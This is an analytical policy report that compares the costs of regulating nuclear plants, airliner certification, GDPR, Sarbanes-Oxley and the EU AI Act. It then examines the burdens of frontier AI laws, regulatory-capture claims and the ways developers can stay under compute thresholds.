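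The minimum time needed to build a nuclear plant doubled, from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s. Interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants started in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those started a decade later, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020). Longer schedules and high interest rates both contributed to that rise.

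The problem returned in 2009, when a new NRC rule on aircraft strikes forced Westinghouse to redesign its AP1000 reactor seven years after applying for approval. The company had to change the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. The redesign affected two projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The estimated cost of Vogtle rose from $14 billion to $25 billion, and the owners of V.C. Summer gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Both projects also had other problems, including misplaced reinforcing steel that delayed each by months.

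Some of the new rules fixed real gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. In 1979 the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a partial meltdown, which experts had thought extremely unlikely.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules?

Eash-Gates and colleagues looked at 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose when builders repeated a design. This was true of all four standard designs they checked, and for three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

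The study then split the cost of one common Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. This figure does not show how much of the increase regulation caused, because extra supervision can result from safety paperwork, poor management or both.

To get closer to the causes, they studied the containment building alone. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they divided the increase roughly as follows:

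- **Safety checks, 30%.** Inspections and quality control slowed work on site.
- **Other declines in performance on site, 40%.** Workers lacked tools and materials, for example, and morale fell.
- **Research and redesign, 30%.** The AP1000 needed a steel shell five times as thick as the older design's.

Safety checks caused part of the fall in labor productivity that made nuclear plants more expensive, so the two explanations overlap. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that nuclear construction workers installed per hour fell by about 40%, and the amount of concrete fell by about 50%. Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in construction generally.

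Safety probably accounts for at least 30% of the rise in this building's cost, since that figure covers only safety checks and the AP1000's redesign also had safety goals, such as keeping the reactor cool in an emergency with less help from operators. But the building made up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. IFP applies the 30% to the rise in the cost of whole plants, though Eash-Gates and colleagues measured it only for this building.

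*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure using a different method. It modeled why a typical American plant finished in 1987 cost more than a well-run one. The typical plant took 98 months to build, compared with 72 for the well-run plant, and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest.

| Who caused the overrun | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
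|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The regulator's share depends on the assumption that the NRC caused all the rework from incomplete designs. The model also leaves out the cost of safety rules that both plants had to meet, so it mostly measures disruption.

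IFP cites a 1980 study that estimated regulation raised plant costs by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. That estimate covers an earlier period, when the NRC and its predecessor were adding rules quickly, and it includes the cost of meeting the rules as well as the disruption. The range of a fifth to a third may therefore be far too low for those years.

### Why costs differed between countries

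Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus's own account for the Breakthrough Institute, describes consistent declines in South Korea, stable or falling costs in Japan and India, and very small increases in France. In the United States, costs fell for over a decade before they began to rise in the 1970s. According to the Cato Institute, costs increased by 50% to 200% for the 51 American reactors finished after Three Mile Island.

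Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected the conclusion. They made four main objections:

- The figures were "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if a company could build the plant in one night. This hides much of the cost of delay.
- The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labor and start-up costs. Adding that and the interest would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.
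- The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody had audited them independently.
- The early American declines came from small demonstration reactors and a few plants sold at a fixed price, which reveal little about later, larger ones.

They also noted that South Korea was the only country in the data where costs seemed to fall in the modern era. They agreed that stricter rules after Three Mile Island raised costs, but pointed out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the accident.

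These objections seriously weaken the claim that nuclear costs have no tendency to rise. They weaken less the finding, which both sides accept, that the size of the increase varied between countries. But comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of safety rules, because the countries also differed in how their utilities worked, how large their reactors were and how much they cooperated with other countries.

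### What the reforms since 2025 have changed

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, according to the White House's *Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The main changes so far are:

- **A new licensing route.** In March 2026 the NRC finished an optional set of rules that rely more on calculated risks than on detailed prescriptions, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.
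- **Environmental reviews.** Since May 2026, applicants whose projects fit certain assumptions can use general findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).
- **Test data.** Applicants can reuse evidence from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tested, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*.
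- **Hearings.** A rule published in November 2026 sets strict deadlines for hearings on disputed licenses, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports.

The NRC has not yet finished the reform that deals with rules changing during construction. Its July 2026 proposal would make it harder for the commission to demand design changes once building has begun. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the chairman expected a final version to reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

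Reviews have already become faster. In September 2026 the NRC gave the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, a permit to build a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months shorter than planned, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The utility applied in May 2025 and expects to start selling electricity in December 2033, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*, so the review makes up only about a seventh of that period. The utility has not set a date to start building and will need a separate license to run the reactor. It is too early to tell whether the reforms will make construction cheaper.

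Faster reviews may also reduce safety. The NRC is losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace its most experienced people.

### How the FAA approves an airliner

The FAA approves an airliner's design, its production and each finished plane. Approving the design, called type certification, takes the longest. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety standards apply and how to show that the plane meets them, and then the manufacturer runs the tests. For the 737 MAX 10, Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights totaling more than 2,000 hours, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The FAA normally holds an airliner to the standards in force when the manufacturer applied, provided approval comes within five years. This protects manufacturers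 from rule changes like those that disrupted nuclear construction.

The FAA also lets some of a manufacturer's employees make checks on the agency's behalf. The agency can then hire fewer engineers, and the manufacturer does not have to wait for them. The risk is that these employees depend on the company they are checking.

On the 737 MAX 8, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down on the reading of a single sensor. False readings triggered it on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and both planes crashed. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing, and that some Boeing employees acting for the agency had not passed on important information. The FAA grounded the MAX for about 20 months.

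The MAX 8 won approval in about five years. The MAX 7, a smaller version, took more than eight, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). The MAX 10 won approval in October 2026, more than nine years after Boeing introduced it and six years after Boeing had planned to start delivering it. Boeing probably lost more time on these two models than delegation had saved on the MAX 8.

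Tighter rules explain only part of those delays. A 2020 law required more documentation of safety assessments and more study of how pilots respond to failures. In 2025 Boeing was still seeking an exemption for a system that did not meet stricter requirements, according to FlightGlobal's *Alaska Airlines now expects first Boeing 737 Max 10 delivery*. But Boeing also had to fix a fault in the engines' anti-ice system, the kind of problem certification is meant to find.

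Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the cost of certification, perhaps because manufacturers use many of the same tests to develop a plane and to get it approved. The commercial effects of delay are easier to see. Airlines had ordered 1,555 MAX 10s that Boeing could not deliver, more than 30% of its undelivered MAX orders, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Khaleej Times reports that the wait helped Airbus win more of the market for large single-aisle planes.

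The FAA still relied on delegation after the crashes. It took over the final check on each finished MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, and the two began taking alternate weeks, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. The agency said this would free its inspectors to look more closely at the production line.

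Flying has become far safer under this system. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at MIT, estimated that one airline passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, even with the MAX crashes included. Certification doesn't account for all of it, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved.

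### Why Amodei wants aviation-style testing

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers:

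- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

Outside testing would avoid the most obvious weakness of the MAX's certification, the FAA's reliance on Boeing. Private testers could still go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them, so government inspection would matter a lot. California's SB 53, which lets large developers write their own safety plans, relies on companies even more than the FAA did.

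Amodei thinks aviation may not remain the right model for AI regulation for long. If the most powerful systems come to threaten humanity as a whole, he expects that stricter rules will be needed, closer to those for nuclear materials that could be used in weapons.

### How AI compares with reactors and aircraft

AI standards are at least as unsettled as nuclear standards were in the 1970s, but changing them would usually waste less money. Repeating a test the size of METR's OpenAI investigation would cost a tiny fraction of what a leading training run costs. A rule that forced a developer to restart a run, for example by banning some of the data, would be expensive. Lawmakers could avoid this by copying the FAA and applying the standards in force when a run starts. Developers could then ignore newly discovered dangers until the next run, but that matters less for AI than for reactors, because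 a run lasts months and a reactor can take a decade to build.

Aircraft makers can spread the cost of one approval over thousands of identical planes, and AI developers can spread it further because copying a model costs almost nothing. But AI developers replace their models so quickly that they would need approvals much more often. Aviation, like medical device regulation, has a shorter approval route for updates, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design from the 1960s. The software behind the MAX crashes was one of the changes, which shows the danger of giving AI updates the same shortcut.

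Harm is easiest to measure in aviation, where airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and investigators can usually find out why a plane crashed. Nuclear regulators had few accidents to learn from, so they imagined ways a reactor could fail and required several layers of protection against each. AI regulators would be in a similar position, because they could count smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but would have to guess how often these might lead to a disaster. They would probably add requirements after each surprise, as the NRC did.

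## What did continuing duties do to software, data and financial firms?

Rules that let a firm keep operating while it documents its work, reports problems and submits to audits seem to have cost large firms little. The EU's data protection law raised the running costs of European firms by less than 1% in the three industries where economists measured the effect. Small and new firms suffered more, but the most dramatic estimate, that the law removed a third of the apps in Google's store, is probably far too high. Most frontier AI laws now in force impose similar duties.

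Most of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in April 2016 and began to apply on May 25, 2018. It covers firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU, even if the firms are based elsewhere. They must keep records of how they use the data, assess the risks, report breaches quickly, and correct or delete a person's data on request. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. The EU AI Act also ties its maximum fine to revenue, but at 3%.

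### New apps and start-ups

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages launches prevents some successful apps as well as failures. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from the store.

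Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attributed most of the disappearances to Google. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it later removed apps that their developers had not updated. It had never removed apps on that scale before. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost about 8% of its apps before the GDPR took effect and about 10% in the quarters after it, so the rate of loss barely changed.

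Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes but concluded that they came too early or too late to explain the sudden exits. The Oxford objection is stronger, because the study had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. The study's survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law did some harm. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's clean-up can't explain those answers. But they don't imply a loss close to one-third, since a developer who removed one app may have kept several others.

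Venture investment in the EU also fell relative to the United States and the rest of the world after the GDPR took effect in 2018, according to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021). The relative decline was much smaller after the EU passed the law in 2016. The newest ventures, ventures that relied on data and ventures that sold to consumers had the largest declines.

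The size of the drop is less certain. DCI, a group that publicized an earlier version of the paper, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. Together, those figures would mean that the total amount raised fell by about half relative to the comparison group. When the final version came out, AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported a 36% drop in investment.

Both estimates assume that European deals would otherwise have grown as fast as American ones. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), US investors' deals in American ventures rose from about 200 a month in 2014 to about 350 after the GDPR took effect, while their deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 to 50. Some of the widening gap therefore reflects American growth that may have had nothing to do with privacy law.

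A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that US investors became less likely to lead a funding round for an EU venture or to fund one alone. The law may have discouraged foreign investment partly because the lead investor usually investigates the company and negotiates the terms, which is harder to do from abroad when the company's legal risks are unfamiliar.

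### The cost to firms that kept operating

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) gives the best estimate of what the GDPR cost established firms. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American firms and used 15% less computing.

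To turn those changes into costs, the researchers first estimated how easily firms can swap data for computing. They found that the two work best together, and that when data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, a firm cuts its ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%. A large fall in stored data therefore points to a large rise in the full cost of data, including the risk of fines and the staff time for keeping records. On average, the GDPR had the same effect as a 22.4% rise in the cost of data.

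| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the right-hand column are much smaller because data made up only 23% of firms' combined spending on data and computing, and that spending was a small part of their costs. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase still came to €18.1 billion a year.

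Larger firms and firms that used more computing had smaller increases. But the study left out multinational companies, one-off costs such as redesigning a product, and any effect on innovation, and it could not count the benefits of privacy. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and up to $70 million for large ones. A $70 million bill would be about 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized research and development spending in the first half of 2026. It also falls between the low and high estimates of a large AI developer's compliance costs, $23 million and $182 million.

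### Why size changes the burden

American data show a more complicated pattern than compliance costs simply weighing most on the smallest firms, as a fixed cost should. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used detailed records of workers' occupations and tasks to estimate that firms paid between 1.34% and 3.33% of all wages for work on complying with government rules from 2002 to 2014. They put the total for 2014 at $239 billion.

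Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Their share was 47% higher than the smallest firms' and 18% higher than large firms', so large firms' share was still about 25% higher than the smallest firms'. Small firms are exempt from some rules and may attract less attention from regulators, while firms with more than 500 employees spread fixed costs over a bigger payroll.

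The measure covers only a firm's own staff, so it misses delays and the cost of outside lawyers. Trebbi and colleagues don't think leaving out the lawyers matters much, because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing.

Rules that start at a certain size can also make firms stop growing. In France, many labor rules begin when a firm has 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovated dropped just below that threshold. Firms there also responded less when demand for their products rose, probably because growing would have taken them over it.

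In an earlier version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues used these patterns to estimate that the rules cut French innovation by 5.4%. Four fifths of the loss came from each firm innovating less, and the rest from having smaller and fewer firms. The harm appeared only in small improvements to existing technology. A firm that expects to pass 50 employees anyway has a reason to attempt something big, because a small success would bring the extra costs without much revenue to pay for them. The national figure depends on a model of the whole economy, so it is weaker evidence than the dip below 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues also note that they estimated the costs of the rules but not their benefits, such as job security.

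Audits are a closer comparison for the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess their safeguards against accounting errors and fraud, and many of these companies must also pay an outside auditor to check the safeguards. A yearly AI audit would similarly examine a company's procedures.

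Companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying with Section 404. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used that cutoff to separate the rule's cost from other changes affecting American companies. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as intended, but compliance also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms. Because the study compared companies near the $75 million cutoff, it provides little evidence about companies worth thousands of times as much.

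Compliance rules can also push customers toward large suppliers. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that appeared to be in France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their ties with suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

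Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. The rebound is hard to interpret because the number of suppliers per site was already growing before the GDPR and the researchers had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have stopped complying. The advertising market, which regulators criticized most, was still 6.3% more concentrated at the end of 2018.

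### When rules pay back some of their cost

In the 1990s Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard, argued that strict rules can make firms more competitive if the rules set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it. He thought firms would find improvements they had overlooked. Economists now distinguish a weak Porter hypothesis, that such rules prompt innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

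Most tests of these hypotheses have used pollution rules. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that when an American industry's pollution-control costs rose, the industry later spent more on research but did not obtain more patents. Later studies have generally supported the weak hypothesis more than the strong one.

Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of suppliers that help with privacy more than doubled in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect. This new market for compliance tools is a kind of innovation, but it mostly helps firms meet the rule itself. Apps collected less personal information after the GDPR, though Janßen and colleagues noted that this partly continued an earlier trend.

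Trust could bring a larger benefit, because investors may accept a lower return from a company whose accounts they believe, making it cheaper for the company to raise money. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) gives this as a reason why Section 404 might have increased investment. Iliev's result suggests that for small firms, any such gain did not cover the cost.

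An AI audit might reassure business customers in the same way, because a bank or hospital can't easily test a frontier model for itself. The benefit would depend on whether customers trusted the auditor, and there hasn't yet been time to see in any market how much they would pay for that assurance.

### The EU AI Act so far

The clearest measurement of the AI Act's effect on companies comes from *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, which looked at share prices around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the Act. Companies that did more business in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns on the news. The effect was stronger for companies making high-risk AI and for those with experience of complying with earlier rules. The researchers suggest that investors saw familiarity with EU regulation as an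 advantage.

Investors may not have thought the Act would help the AI industry as a whole. A rule that hurts every company can still raise the share price of the one it hurts least, since that company may win customers from its rivals. The 2021 proposal came before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models, so the result is weak evidence about frontier developers.

There is little evidence on how continuing duties affected products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* covered an October 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulations, while 60% had not. Developers gave data handling and safety checks as the main reasons, so some of these changes may have been due more to the GDPR than to the AI Act.

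Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for signs that developers had reacted to the AI Act. Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, only 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned it. Most of these pages contained a sentence or two claiming compliance or passing responsibility to users.

One publisher announced that it had withdrawn two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to prepare for the Act and partly to tidy up its range of models. Another wrote that the Act did not cover its model because training had used less than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act itself. A search of public pages can't find developers who comply without mentioning the law there, or models that companies chose never to release in Europe.

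Investment totals are a poor guide too, because a few huge deals dominate them. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), computing infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but most of that came from a single combination of investor and country. Counting only the EU's 27 members, the share was 28%, and investment was still no higher than in 2021. The Act may have held investment down, but 2021 was a peak year for venture capital generally. The Commission could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so any effect of enforcement on them would barely be visible yet.

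### What applies to the largest AI developers

The findings about apps, venture deals and small listed companies should not apply to the handful of companies that train frontier models, because a cost that makes a two-person app business give up is trivial for them. The venture findings could still matter for young companies that build products on frontier models, or for a start-up that needs outside money to train its own.

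Demirer's and Trebbi's results are more relevant because both found that the burden falls as firms become large. Excluding compute, Anthropic spent at most about $3.8 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, or $7.6 billion a year. If all of that were pay, Trebbi's range of 1.34% to 3.33% would roughly imply compliance costs of $100 million to $250 million a year. That estimate covers every kind of regulation, including tax and employment law, so AI rules alone should cost less unless they are unusually heavy.

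Trebbi's peak at 500 employees suggests a risk for mid-sized AI companies, which can be big enough to fall under the full rules but too small to spread the cost. The French evidence on thresholds matters mainly for companies close to one. A revenue threshold would probably not hold back a successful AI company for long. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold in a year, and at that rate a company would grow from $400 million to California's $500 million threshold in about a month. Compute thresholds are easier to stay under. A smaller developer that earns little from its models might well stop at 9×10^25 FLOP to avoid the duties that begin at 10^26.

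Fines based on worldwide revenue could affect even the richest developers. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU users dropped more suppliers than websites with a large share, and suggested that the size of the fines was the reason. The AI Act's maximum fine equals 15% of a year's European revenue for a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, and a year and a half of European revenue for one that earns 2% there. The second developer might reasonably decide to release its newest model somewhere else first, which would delay Europeans' access without slowing the model's training.

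## Who bears the cost, and who escapes it?

The largest developers would pay most of the cost of American frontier rules, because lawmakers aimed the expensive duties at them. That weakens the criticism that the rules protect big companies from competition. The criticism is stronger against the antitrust exemption that Anthropic also wants. Developers can avoid a compute threshold by using less compute or training differently. Moving a laboratory abroad helps much less, since the EU's rules apply to any company that sells in the EU.

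### Why lawmakers set thresholds

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller budget. The lower estimate of a large developer's compliance costs is $23 million a year. That was 0.12% of Anthropic's research and development spending, but it would be 46% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year. A start-up would have less to test, but even a tenth of that cost would take almost 5% of its budget.

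Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York avoid this by sparing small companies the heaviest duties. Amodei has pointed to both laws as examples of how to protect smaller labs. Start-ups dispute this, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They may worry that costs will reach them indirectly, since many build their products on the large companies' models. That effect looks small. Anthropic could recover the higher cost estimate, $182 million a year, by raising its prices about 0.3%, based on its third-quarter sales.

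### Do the rules protect incumbents?

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thinks the leading companies want rules for selfish reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Sacks replied on X that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred rules first, he would see "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own interests, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reported. He also accused them of wanting friendly evaluators, such as METR, to police competitors that were not at the frontier.

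Two days later Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said such companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq reports that he also warned of "moat digging", meaning that the companies were building defenses against newer rivals.

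The costliest rules fall on the incumbents. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five companies, each with billions of dollars in revenue, and a newcomer would not need a licensed verifier until it had grown to that size. Until then, it would have a small cost advantage over the incumbents, so the requirement would not be a barrier to entry.

Neither the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier nor the EU's threshold has a revenue floor, so a well-funded newcomer would owe some duties from its first large training run. Writing a report would cost little compared with the run itself, but the EU also requires testing and security measures. A rule requiring approval before release would be a more serious barrier, as the FDA's strictest approval process seems to have been for new device companies.

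The capture charge is more convincing against the antitrust exemption. Leading companies that agree to slow down together no longer risk losing customers to each other, and they could use the same meetings to protect their prices. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Amodei had described his own request as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

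AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that antitrust experts thought existing law already allowed companies to cooperate on preventing catastrophes. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written "behind an antitrust waiver" by a few companies with shared commercial interests. He competes with those companies, so he has an interest too. But if the experts are right, a broad exemption would do little for safety while raising a lot of suspicion. Agreeing on a joint delay probably carries more legal risk than talking about safety. Sacks urged the two leaders to agree not to build superintelligence, but he also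 told them to stop asking for the legal cover that such an agreement might require.

A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the duopoly Sacks described. Ferguson worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction, and the spending figures support him. In the third quarter alone, Anthropic spent about 54 times as much on compute and infrastructure as the higher estimate of its annual compliance costs. Compliance is a minor obstacle for a newcomer that has to match that spending.

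### Why a fixed threshold covers more models each year

Developers use more compute every year, so a threshold that catches only the leading models today will catch ordinary ones later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how fast this will happen. They projected that the total compute companies use for AI will grow about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of this compute would go to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

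| | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (California threshold) | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. Its projections rise from about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those dates would give a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range. The uncertainty is large, since Epoch AI's cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80 models.

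Public information from late 2026 gives a reason to expect somewhat fewer notifiable models than Epoch AI's median scenario implies. That scenario assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold each year, so a run of about 2.3×10^27 FLOP should have followed Grok 4 within a year, but Grok 4 is still the largest known run. Either developers have become more secretive or they now use more of their compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. The European Commission should have a better count than outsiders because developers have to notify it of these models.

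Kumar and Manning warn that the forecast is not a count of the models that EU rules will cover. Some of the forecast models will be Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, and image generators may not qualify as general-purpose models. But the rules could also reach companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out.

The total cost of this drift would be modest. At The Future Society's estimates of about €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, the total for 165 models would be €130 million to €230 million. But more of the cost would fall on companies well behind the frontier, since a 10^25 run should cost about 70% less in three years if chips keep improving at the current rate. Regulators would also have to spread their few technical experts over many unremarkable models.

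One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would count, since a rival's bigger run might raise the threshold. A model that could help someone build a weapon would also no longer be covered once the threshold rose above it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

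*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to plan for changing what they measure as well as their values. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal center to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track risk better, but a developer usually can't tell what a model will be able to do before training it.

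### Ways around a compute threshold

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to train below it. A developer that stayed under 10^26 FLOP would train with less than a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. A company that wants to lead would probably not accept that limit, but one selling cheaper models might.

Distillation lets a developer keep much of a large model's skill in a small model that can stay far below the threshold. The developer trains a large model, has it write answers to millions of questions, and trains a much smaller model on the answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below 10^26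 FLOP.

A developer can also shift compute from training to use. Since o1, many models have produced long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better when they reason for longer. The compute used for this reasoning does not count toward a training threshold. A threshold for single models also does not account for dozens of small models working together on one task.

Caputo (2025) argued that compute thresholds worked well while developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, because regulators could anticipate those runs and put the burden on the big companies best able to bear it. He saw growing evidence that this period was ending. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the change by including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it still counts only training compute.

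Even an honest developer could struggle to add up its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions:

- Does the compute used to generate training data count?
- If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice?
- Does a failed training technique count if it left the model no better?
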